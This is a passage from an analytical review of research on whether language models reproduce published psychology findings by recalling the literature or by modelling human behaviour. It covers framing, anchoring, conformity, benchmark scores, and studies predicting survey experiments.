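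When the prompt named the effect, the model chose the certain option in 99.4% of gain versions and 37.5% of loss versions of the disease problem. Both percentages are well above the published 72% and 22%, and the effect was larger for the invented scenario than for the disease problem, whose wording appears in many papers and textbooks. Neither finding would be expected if the model were repeating the published result from memory.

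The results fit a more general kind of recall. A model could have learned from the literature that people in framing experiments play safe when the wording mentions gains and gamble when it mentions losses. It could then apply this pattern to any scenario once the prompt says what kind of experiment it is. Bose suggests that familiar wording may hold the model closer to a remembered answer, leaving it freer to apply the pattern to new material. This is still a version of the literature account, because a model that had absorbed the tendency from ordinary human writing should show it without being given the name of the effect.

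Two other explanations remain possible. The model may change its behaviour whenever a prompt shows that someone is testing it, or it may treat the name as an instruction, since "framing effect" implies that framing should matter. Bose proposes mislabelling the task, for example by calling a conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model then behaved as the label suggests, that would suggest it was responding to the words of the prompt rather than recognising the experiment. He has not yet run this test.

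The larger effect on new material also needs more support, because it comes from comparing one textbook scenario with one invented one, and a peculiarity of either could have produced it. With the cooperative persona, the effect was no larger for the invented scenario (0.537) than for the disease scenario (0.562).

When the effect was named, the sceptical persona reversed it, to −0.319 on the disease problem and −0.456 on the invented one, so the model gambled more often when the wording mentioned gains than when it mentioned losses. The model may infer from the name what the experimenter expects, then disagree because of the persona. With the name hidden, the same persona reduced how often the model chose the certain option in the disease problem, from nearly always to about half the time. No single human tendency would produce all of these results, and Bose treats the personas as instructions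 to the model, without assuming that they simulate a personality.

### Anchoring and conformity follow different rules

Naming the effect hardly changed anchoring. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was zero for every persona, whether or not the effect was named, because the model gave the answer it already had. On questions about invented quantities, its answers were close to the anchor.

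A sensible person might also produce the second result, even though it looks like an extreme bias, because the anchor is the only information available about the size of a made-up commodity. The model doesn't show the intermediate human pattern, in which people know something about the answer but the anchor still shifts their estimates. Testing for that pattern would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

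Results from weaker models are a rough substitute. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. It calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities the model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. To limit recall, it left the African-countries question out of its rankings and asked about other groups of UN members, such as Asian or French-speaking countries, with several pairs of anchors 55 points apart. The average was usually higher with the higher anchor, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. These models probably knew the answers less well than gpt-oss-120B did, which would explain why they anchored on real facts.

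In Bose's conformity experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. When the prompt didn't name Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed them. When the prompt named it, the model followed them in 83.3% of trials, more than twice the human rate, and sometimes gave the correct length in its explanation before agreeing with the group. Replacing the lines with invented strings of symbols lowered the rate with the experiment named to 39.2%. Conformity was therefore stronger with familiar material, unlike the framing effect, which was weaker.

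Two other open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, stayed below 1% in all four versions of the conformity experiment, so naming the effect does not influence every model. When the named prompt also included the cooperative persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols. Recall of one particular experiment would produce such a drop. In the same comparison, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which suggests a more general script. Llama 3.3 70B also made more mistakes on the symbols when it answered alone, up to 10%, so the symbol task was harder for it.

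The model did not anchor on familiar facts or show the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. It should have done both if it were acting out whatever experiment the prompt named. It may have avoided these biases because the tasks had an obvious right answer. The sunk-cost prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, and the model could answer the general-knowledge questions from memory. But the lines in Asch's experiment also have an obvious right answer, and the model still answered wrongly. Bose's results don't explain this difference.

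Two of his other experiments show how the method can hide or reverse an effect. One tested whether people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. When the prompt named the study and gave no persona, the model refused to divide points between two groups in 23.8% of runs, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% with the personas. The software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

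The other experiment tested false consensus, which replicated strongly in Many Labs 2. People overestimate how many others share their choice, but the model underestimated it by 3.8 to 18.5 points in every condition. This apparent reversal occurred because the "others" were further runs of the same model, which nearly all made the same choice, while the model estimated only modest majorities, as people might.

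### Twelve studies, ten models

Liu and colleagues tested many more models on effects that hold in people. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, recreates 12 published experiments, including the disease problem, anchoring, the prisoner's dilemma and Asch's work on how people form impressions of others. For 21 of the 45 hypotheses it tests, later human studies of the same or nearly the same contrast found an effect in the same direction. For the other 24, later studies support the broader effect.

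The study tested ten models under four designs: no description of the participant, an instruction to answer as a human in a psychology experiment, added demographic details, and an added life story. Each combination of model and design produced 6,588 simulated participants.

The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the simulated and human results support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the method converts both results into probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent, then adds up the products:

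PAS = (positive × positive) + (negative × negative) + (absent × absent)

For example, the human data might give a 98% probability of a positive effect and 2% of none, while the simulated data give 10% positive, 5% negative and 85% none. PAS is then 0.98 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.115, close to complete disagreement. The overall score averages over tests, hypotheses and studies. It ranged from 0.359 for gpt-oss-120B without a description to 0.589 for GPT-5 Nano with a life story. Simulated human replications, which assumed the published effects were true and used the original sample sizes, averaged 0.848, so even the best model scored far below the level expected from repeating the studies with people.

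The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of human and simulated effects. It is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The score falls if a model's effects are too large or small overall, or if they are large where human effects are small. Scores ranged from −0.008 (Grok 4.1 Fast with demographic details) to 0.292 (GPT-5 Nano with the instruction to answer as a human), compared with 0.972 for the simulated human replications. GPT-5 Nano's effects roughly matched the human effects in overall level and spread, but the correlation between them was only 0.30.

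ECS uses the originally published effect sizes as its target, and these are often inflated even when the effect is real. The original effect size for framing was 1.05, while later meta-analytic averages were 0.31 and 0.52. For students' belief that their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are, the original was 1.31, and later studies found 0.44, 0.70 and 1.04. A model that behaved exactly like the participants in the later studies would therefore score lower than one that had memorised the original papers.

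PAS is less exposed to this problem, and the models also did badly on direction. Where the human study reported an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and overestimates were more common. On the disease problem, most combinations favoured the certain option under both wordings, as gpt-oss-120B did in Bose's hidden-name condition.

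Telling a model to answer as a human participant did not reliably help. It raised PAS by more than 0.02 for 15 hypotheses and lowered it by as much for another 15. Demographic details raised the average score by 0.034 over that instruction, and eight of the ten models improved, but the gain is uncertain because it varied widely between studies. Life stories made almost no difference on average. In a check on two models and two studies, three wordings of the same demographic prompt gave scores that differed by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points.

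Liu and colleagues didn't score hypotheses with mixed, contrary or missing follow-up evidence. The results therefore leave out effects that failed to replicate, so the benchmark can't separate the literature account from the behaviour account. It does measure how often models fail to show effects that they ought to have.

This makes a model's null results on failed effects harder to interpret. If a failed effect appears with probability 0.9 under the literature account and 0.2 under the behaviour account, as in the earlier illustration, a null result multiplies the odds in favour of the behaviour account by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. But if a model that follows the literature shows published effects only half the time, the same null result multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Researchers who report that a model correctly shows no effect should therefore also report how often it shows effects that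 do replicate in humans.

### When a small change of words changes the meaning

Whereas framing changes a problem's wording but keeps its meaning, Schröder and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

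The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points between versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for CENTAUR.

| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
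| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models treated an altered sentence much like the familiar one it resembled. They could be remembering the published scenarios or giving too much weight to the words the two versions share, and people do not respond in either way. Some of the altered sentences were bizarre, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed widely about several of them. Part of the shift in people's ratings may therefore come from puzzled people choosing ratings near the middle. The prisoners example does not have this problem, and GPT-4o-mini still missed the change.

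A high correlation can also hide errors on the original wording. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with 940 people on 60 situations. The ratings correlated highly, but ChatGPT's differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations.

### Pretraining and later tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, for example by training it to follow instructions or reason through problems. If human-like biases come from human writing, as the literature and behaviour accounts both hold, they should enter during pretraining.

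Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models get their biases from instruction data by swapping that data between two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each base model on its own data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every version. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases.

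One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Tuning moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50, and most versions of each model kept the same sign after the swap. Tuning seems to bring out a tendency whose direction pretraining has already set.

The grouping by pretraining was consistent but loose. On a measure of how well models fit their group, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Their result counts against the idea that tuning alone creates the biases, but it doesn't favour the literature account or the behaviour account, since both predict it.

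Post-training can still make a model behave less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments and measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models from three families predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average effect size of the loss was 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training.

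These are small effects, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Less varied answers can't fully explain the gap, because a model's favourite answer also matched people's choices less often after post-training, which wouldn't happen if the model had only become more certain of the same answer. Adding a participant's age, education and other details to the prompt barely changed the predictions for that person, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

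Whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and in choices between two lotteries, about twice as often.

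Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training teaches a model how people ought to choose, which helps it predict their choices when they act sensibly but not when retaliation or reputation comes into play. The disease problem would be a good test of this explanation. Like the lotteries, it is a single choice between a certain and a risky option, but people don't choose consistently. If the explanation is right, base models should predict people's choices better than post-trained models there, even though they do worse on lotteries in general.

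Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues found that CENTAUR, a Llama model tuned on human responses, predicted people's responses better than its base model on experiments outside its training set, by an average of 0.28. In Schröder and colleagues' test, however, CENTAUR did no better than the base model. The gain may be limited to tasks that resemble ordinary psychology experiments.

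### Models that reason before answering

Psychologists often attribute anchoring to quick, intuitive judgement and expect careful thought to weaken it. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, using simulated price negotiations over 161 items from an online marketplace. One model played the seller and another the buyer. In the anchoring condition, they prompted the seller to open with a price above its target.

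Each deal scored 1 for the buyer at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price counted as acceptable, so paying more than that gave a negative score. With GPT-4o in both roles, the buyer's average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 when the seller used an anchor. Telling the buyer about the tactic raised the score only to −0.35. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Some of this effect may not be bias, because a high opening price also gives the buyer information about what the seller hopes to get.

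Takenami and colleagues then gave the buyer's role to o1 and QwQ, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and the anchor influenced them less. This agrees with Ong's finding that step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect of kind and selfish pictures in two models, and with Binz and colleagues' finding of a larger loss for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned ones. The evidence so far covers a few models and tasks, and o1 and QwQ are no longer recent.

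Warning a model about a bias works less consistently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models chose the first option listed in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. Prompts designed to counter this tendency greatly reduced it, but similar prompts slightly worsened a set of judgement biases that included anchoring and sunk cost.

Resistance to anchoring is an advantage in a model that negotiates on someone's behalf, but it makes a simulated participant less realistic, because real buyers do anchor. A researcher who used a reasoning model to predict how customers respond to a high opening price would probably underestimate the effect.

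## 156 published experiments compared with three models

Framing, anchoring and the best-known failed effects are famous, so each probably appears many times in a model's training text. Most published experiments are far more obscure, and researchers rarely repeat them. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025), Cui, Li and Zhou ran 156 such experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, which newer models have since surpassed. The three models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, well above the 49% of papers that held up when the SCORE teams repeated them with people.

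### How the team chose and ran the experiments

Each experiment asked participants to read a scenario, often about work, and say how they would judge it or respond. Li Ning, who led the study, explains in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that such scenarios seemed suitable for a model because human participants don't need to have experienced them either.

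The team searched Google Scholar for terms such as "scenario" and "vignette" and drew articles at random from five leading psychology and management journals, published between 2015 and 2024. They excluded experiments that relied on participants' real experiences, priming an emotion or motive, bodily measurements or observed behaviour, repeated sessions, or people interacting. Several of the best-known effects that failed to replicate come from these kinds of studies, so the remaining experiments may replicate better than average.

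The first version of the paper tested only GPT-4, on 154 experiments with 618 main effects (the average difference one factor makes) and 138 interactions (where the effect of one factor depends on another). According to its supplement, the team tried twelve temperature settings. Low settings gave nearly identical answers, and at 2.0 GPT-4 sometimes chose 7 on a seven-point scale and explained it as "neutral". The team chose 1.0 and collected 1.5 times as many answers as the original study had participants, to allow for unusable answers.

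They also tested every prompt on the chat website, collecting three to five answers per condition. They checked whether the model had taken in the manipulation and whether the group averages were in the same order as in the published study. If a prompt failed, they rewrote it. Some changes only made the material clearer, for example by describing a picture in words. Others told GPT-4 how to respond. In two experiments about team members' gender, the prompt said that the answer "should reflect common gender stereotypes".

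Cui and colleagues write that the changes were meant to help GPT-4 understand the scenarios without steering its answers. But requiring a prompt to reproduce the published order of averages before the real run selects for agreement with the original paper. Aher and colleagues avoided this by adjusting their prompts only until the answers had a valid format.

The supplement gives a rough idea of how much the match rate could depend on rewriting the prompts. Of the 470 main effects that were significant in the original studies, 185 came from experiments with adapted prompts. GPT-4 matched 73% of those and 81% of the rest, or 78% overall. If none of the 185 had matched without the changes, the overall rate would have been 49%. The rate with the original prompts would probably have been a good deal higher than that, because a test with so few answers will reject some sound prompts by chance.

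### What the three models reproduced

The match rate includes only effects that were significant in the original experiment. A model's result counted as a match only if it was significant and in the same direction as the original. The table gives the ranges for the three models in the final version.

| Measure | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects matched | 73–81% |
| Interactions matched | 46–63% |
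| Effect size compared with the original (Fisher's z) | About 2 to 3 times as large |
| Significant results where the original found none | 68–83% |

Fisher's z is a transformation of the correlation r, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), and is close to r when r is small. The median original effect in the SCORE papers, r = 0.25, has z = 0.26. Doubling z gives r = 0.47 and tripling it gives r = 0.64. In Cohen's d, a medium effect of 0.52 becomes 1.07 or 1.69. The SCORE replications found smaller effects than the original papers, so a model that inflates the published effects moves further from the human results.

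The order of the effects held up better than their size. In the first version, GPT-4's effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the original ones. Tyner and colleagues found 0.43 between the original studies and their human replications, so GPT-4 tracked the published sizes about as well as new participants did. The two may have tracked them in different ways, though. If GPT-4 and the new participants were related only through the original results, the correlation between them would be only about 0.2.

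Other tests against published results gave similar rates. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) from media research, but only 27% of interactions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran nine laboratory experiments from operations management on eleven models, and newer and larger models matched more of the results.

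Inflated effects may be less of a problem in recent models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 522 people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's ratings and 16.8% in the ratings of Llama 3.2, a small open model. This was a single experiment, and the results differed widely between the two models.

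### Race, gender and ethics

The models did worse on socially sensitive topics. As an example, Hullman and colleagues cite a fall in the match rate for main effects from 77% to 42%. In the first version, a regression controlling for several other features of each study found that the odds of a match were about 76% lower when an experiment involved race or ethnicity, and 46% lower when it involved ethics. Gender made no clear difference in that regression, although the final version lists it among the weak areas.

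Cui and colleagues attribute the weakness to the safeguards developers train into their models. According to Tsinghua University, the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms. In two experiments, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to questions about ethical decisions, even with a rewritten prompt, and the team left those effects out of the analysis.

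Some of the matches in this area are also hard to interpret. One adapted prompt told GPT-4 to consider a job candidate's name and ethnicity and the general stereotypes about each group, an instruction that no human participant received. If the ratings then differ by ethnicity, the result shows that GPT-4 has learned the stereotypes, but the instruction is enough to explain the difference.

### Why a match with a paper may be a mismatch with people

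If 49% of the published findings would replicate with new participants, a model that answered exactly as those participants would, with similar sample sizes, would match about 49% of the papers. A model that matched more than that would have to reproduce some findings that people would not, and one that matched every paper would disagree with people about 51% of them.

Out of 100 published findings, 49 would replicate in people. A model that matches 73 of the 100 therefore matches at least 24 that would not replicate, and a model that matches 81 matches at least 32. In general, if a share R of the findings would replicate and a model matches a share M, then at least a share M − R of the findings are ones the model matches but people would not show.

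The models showed at least 24 to 32 of the 51 findings that would fail to replicate, or 47% to 63%. Those 24 to 32 findings are 24% to 32% of all the findings and 33% to 40% of those the models showed (24/73 and 32/81). By comparison, the four later models in the Many Labs 2 rerun showed 4 of 14 failed effects.

The bound assumes the best case, that the model reproduces every finding that would replicate. No model in the Many Labs 2 reruns came close to reproducing them all. If a model's matches were unrelated to whether a finding replicates, 51% of them would be findings that fail to replicate, or 37 of the 73 matches and 41 of the 81.

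Sample size does not explain the high match rates either. Tyner and colleagues report a median of 545 participants in the replications, about 2.6 times the median of 206 in the original studies. The models had only 1.5 times the original sample size and still reached significance more often than the replications did.

### How much depends on the 49%

Nobody has repeated all 156 experiments with new people, so their replication rate has to be estimated from other papers. In SCORE, the fields closest to those Cui and colleagues sampled were business and psychology, whose papers replicated at 47.2% and 49.0%. But SCORE covered papers from 2009 to 2018 and many kinds of quantitative research, including studies of existing data. The 156 experiments might replicate more often, since text scenarios may be easier to repeat and journals may have become stricter by 2024.

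The 49% replication rate is also calculated by paper, whereas Cui and colleagues counted individual effects. SCORE's rate by claim was 55%. The table shows how the bound changes with the replication rate.

| Assumed replication rate | Findings a model shows that would fail in people, per 100 tested | Share of the model's matches |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (SCORE, by paper) | At least 24 to 32 | 33–40% |
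| 55% (SCORE, by claim) | At least 18 to 26 | 25–32% |
| 64% (the 14 text studies from Many Labs 2) | At least 9 to 17 | 12–21% |
| 85% (the first Many Labs project) | No lower bound | No lower bound |

Cui and colleagues compare GPT-4's rate with the 85% from the first Many Labs project and the 36% to 47% from another large replication effort. They suggest that GPT-4 may pick up weak effects that human replications miss. If their 156 experiments replicate at 85%, the models' match rates are not concerning. But an 85% rate would make the experiments far more reliable than the business and psychology papers in SCORE, and the exclusions alone seem unlikely to explain the difference.

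Some of the findings that failed to replicate are probably real but small, and a model that shows them gets the direction of the effect right. But a model that shows such a finding at two or three times its published size is still badly wrong about how people behave.

The bound is uninformative for sensitive topics because the 42% match rate is below the replication rate. People might reproduce about as many of those findings as the models do, but they could reproduce different ones.

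### Significant results where people showed none

The models found significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that the original studies reported as not significant. The simplest form of the literature account predicts that they would show no effect in these cases, because they would have learned how each study turned out. Cui and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the details of ten of the articles, and it could not supply them. That test is weak, because a model may have learned the main finding from an abstract without being able to describe the design. Still, the models do not seem to have been repeating the result of each paper.

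A looser version of the literature account is still possible. Almost 90% of the results in SCORE's sample of papers were significant, so a model trained on such papers could have learned that changing a scenario usually matters. It would then show a difference whether or not the particular study found one.

GPT-4's results in the first version fit this pattern. It got a significant result for 86.5% of the main effects and for 71.6% of those where the original study had found no significant effect. Since 76.7% of the original effects were significant, its rate on those must have been about 91%. A significant result from GPT-4 is therefore only weak evidence that the original study found one. It multiplies the odds by 0.91 / 0.716 = 1.27, which raises the probability from 77% to 81%.

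Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra significant results with GPT-4. The results may be false positives, or they may be real effects that the original studies were too small or too noisy to find. Li Ning favours a version of the second explanation. He argues that people's minds wander, while repeated calls to a model are essentially the same respondent, so the model's answers differ more between groups and less within them.

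The second explanation is plausible for the original studies, since a study with 63 people per group would usually miss a true effect of d = 0.2. But if a model's effects were the same size as people's, then with 1.5 times as many answers, about 95 per group, it would reach significance about 28% of the time, far below the observed 68% to 83%. If its effects were twice as large, the rate would be nearly 80%.

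The models' results therefore depend on inflated effects even if every original null result hid a real effect. Inflation would also let a trivial difference in wording produce a significant result, even when people do not respond to that difference at all. Li Ning's explanation accounts for the inflation, but it does not establish whether there was any effect in people to inflate.

Cui and colleagues cite the narrower confidence intervals as evidence that the models' data are cleaner. In the first version, the average interval around r shrank from 0.200 for people to 0.130 for GPT-4. But the usual interval around a correlation depends only on the number of answers and the size of the correlation. GPT-4 gave 50% more answers, which together with its more extreme correlations would shrink the interval by about a third, as observed. The narrower intervals are therefore not separate evidence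 that GPT-4's answers measure the same thing with less noise.

### The data that would decide

Large human replications of the null results would separate the two explanations. Testing forty of the null contrasts with 80% power to detect d = 0.2 would take 31,520 answers (two groups of 394 per contrast), or about 3,150 people reading ten short scenarios each. If the effects the models showed are real and at least that large, about 32 or more of the 40 studies should reach significance in the same direction. If there are no effects, about two would be significant by chance, with either direction equally likely.

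A cheaper check would require no human participants. Researchers could give a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a participant number, and analyse the answers with the same sample sizes and tests. About 5% of these comparisons should be significant by chance. If the rate were near 70%, the models' significant results on experiments that found no effect in people would be no reason to suspect a missed human effect. A rate near 5% would rule out the simplest kind of false positive, but not every kind, because the original experiments changed more than a participant number.

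Replicating the significant findings would give a count instead of a bound. Wong and Maier plan such a comparison in a field close to the one Cui and colleagues studied. Their project covers Many Labs 2 and the Management Science Replication Project, which repeated published studies in business and management, but their pilot results come only from Many Labs 2. The data would show the original result, the replication and the model's answer for each finding. The most useful cases would be the published findings that failed to replicate, if the researchers fixed their prompts without looking at either human result.

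## Experiments whose results the model could not have read

Cui and colleagues took their 156 experiments from leading journals, which mostly print positive results. A cleaner test of whether a model has learned how people behave would use experiments included regardless of outcome, some with results that came out too late to be in the model's training text. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues ran such a test in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), which provides the strongest support so far for the behaviour account.

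### An archive that includes null results

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in all. Researchers had preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

An archive of preregistered studies reduces publication bias because it includes studies based on their design and sample, whatever their results. Preregistration alone does not prevent this bias, because researchers can still leave a disappointing result unpublished. But the recorded plan makes it harder for them to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

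Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the 156 comparisons in the archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Of these, 93 showed no significant effect in people, so about 40% of the hypotheses were supported. That is close to the 44% in Registered Reports and far below the 89.6% of results in published papers that Tyner and colleagues counted as significant. A model that had learned only that published experiments usually work would be wrong about most of these comparisons.

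### From simulated answers to predicted effects

The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the survey question that followed, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for a representative range of people in every condition. The predicted effect is the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. For example, if simulated readers of a message about recycling averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale and simulated readers of an unrelated text averaged 3.1, the predicted effect would be 0.3 points.

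Across the archive, these predictions correlated strongly with the effects in people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the results. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the two was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the model and the people made partly different mistakes.

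### After the training cutoff

Some of the 70 studies were neither published nor publicly posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. If GPT-4 had been repeating results from its training text, its accuracy should have dropped sharply on these studies. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the earlier version, slightly above the overall figure. The increase means little, because the two groups contain different experiments and a correlation tends to be higher when the true effects vary more.

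This result rules out the strict form of the literature account, though GPT-4 could still have guessed from similar published experiments. The human forecasters had not seen the results either, and their pooled guesses were about as good. Anyone with a reasonable idea of how Americans respond to messages and survey questions could therefore predict much of the pattern.

A training experiment further supports the behaviour account. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training entirely, the predictions of their best model, which has 14 billion parameters, were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. The training data contained people's answers but not the researchers' conclusions, so the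 improvement must have come from regularities in how people respond. This shows that a model can learn such regularities and apply them to new studies, but not that GPT-4 learned them from ordinary text.

The cutoff test also goes out of date. GPT-4's training data ended early enough to exclude many studies, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them, and the archive is now public. Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, recognised two recent experiments on climate attitudes. It recognised one of them in all 20 calls, though it never reproduced the published survey figure when the prompt contained no persona. Repeating the test on a current model therefore requires new experiments, or predictions collected before the human data exist.

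### Right order, wrong size

Despite the strong correlations, GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A correlation can hide this kind of error. For example, suppose researchers test five messages on people and ask a model to predict the results, with all effects measured in standard deviations of the human answers.

| Message | Effect in people | Model's prediction | Prediction halved |
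|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.88, within the range that Hewitt and colleagues reported. Halving them leaves the correlation unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Message E has no true effect, but the model predicts a nearly medium one. Halving makes the other four predictions almost exact but still leaves E with a small effect, which would be significant in a study with a few hundred simulated answers per group. If message E were a published finding that had failed to replicate, the model's predictions would support it.

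The sum of squared differences between predictions and true effects measures error that the correlation misses. It can be compared with the sum for a rule that always predicts zero. In the example, the sum is 0.5125 for the model and 0.3825 for the rule, so the model's error is 34% larger. Halving the model's predictions reduces its sum to 0.0425, which is 89% smaller than the rule's.

Shao and colleagues did this calculation for GPT-4 on the 156 comparisons, where the correlation was 0.81. The original predictions had only 10% less squared error than predicting zero every time. Multiplying each prediction by a correction factor estimated from the other studies increased the reduction to 66%.

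These figures also give a rough estimate of how much GPT-4 exaggerates effects. The best possible reduction from rescaling equals c², where c is a correlation measured from zero instead of from the average, so c is about √0.66 = 0.81. If the predictions are typically s times as large as the observed effects, the reduction before rescaling is 2cs − s². Setting this equal to 0.10 gives s of about 1.56. The best correction factor is c / s, or 0.52, so when GPT-4 predicts an effect of 0.40, the best guess for people is about 0.21.

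Shao and colleagues also tested how often GPT-4's prediction was close enough to the human result to count as equivalent, meaning that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap fell within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and the rule that always predicts zero passed on 72. The rule also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58, so those 42 provide little evidence about whether the model had learned anything about people.

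The other 16 passes are better evidence, because on these comparisons GPT-4 came close to the human effect and a prediction of zero did not. A model that did not respond to the messages, but whose predictions had the same random variation, would be expected to do this only 1.58 times. GPT-4 therefore had information about which messages work. Shao and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the results of another part of their project, so the exact counts are exploratory, but GPT-4 exceeded the expected count in every variation of the analysis they tried.

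Shao and colleagues divided both the human and the predicted effects by the human standard deviation, so the gaps between simulated groups must have been too large in scale points. The narrow spread of GPT-4's answers, which produced the enormous effect sizes in the Many Labs 2 reruns, therefore cannot explain the exaggeration. GPT-4 may have learned inflated effect sizes from the published literature. The typical effect in SCORE's original papers was about two and a half times as large as in the replications, and a model that had learned from such papers would overestimate new effects by a similar factor. GPT-4 may also overestimate effects because it processes every word of a message, while survey participants skim. Comparing its predictions with the effects among participants who had clearly read the material would help to separate these explanations.

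Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not show the same exaggeration in the climate experiments. Researchers had told people how many others supported action on climate change, for example that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Shao and colleagues put each participant's earlier answers into a prompt and had Sonnet answer with and without the figures on public support. On an index of beliefs about what other people think, the average change was 0.351 standard deviations in people and 0.065 in the simulation. For intentions to act, the planned tests found no overestimation, and Sonnet passed three of the four equivalence checks. However, the human effects on intentions were so small that a prediction of zero would have passed all four.

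The small change in beliefs is also a problem for the simplest version of the prompt account. The prompt contained the new information, yet the simulated answers moved less than a fifth as far as people's did.

### Megastudies and effects that need replication

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many interventions with the same aim. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

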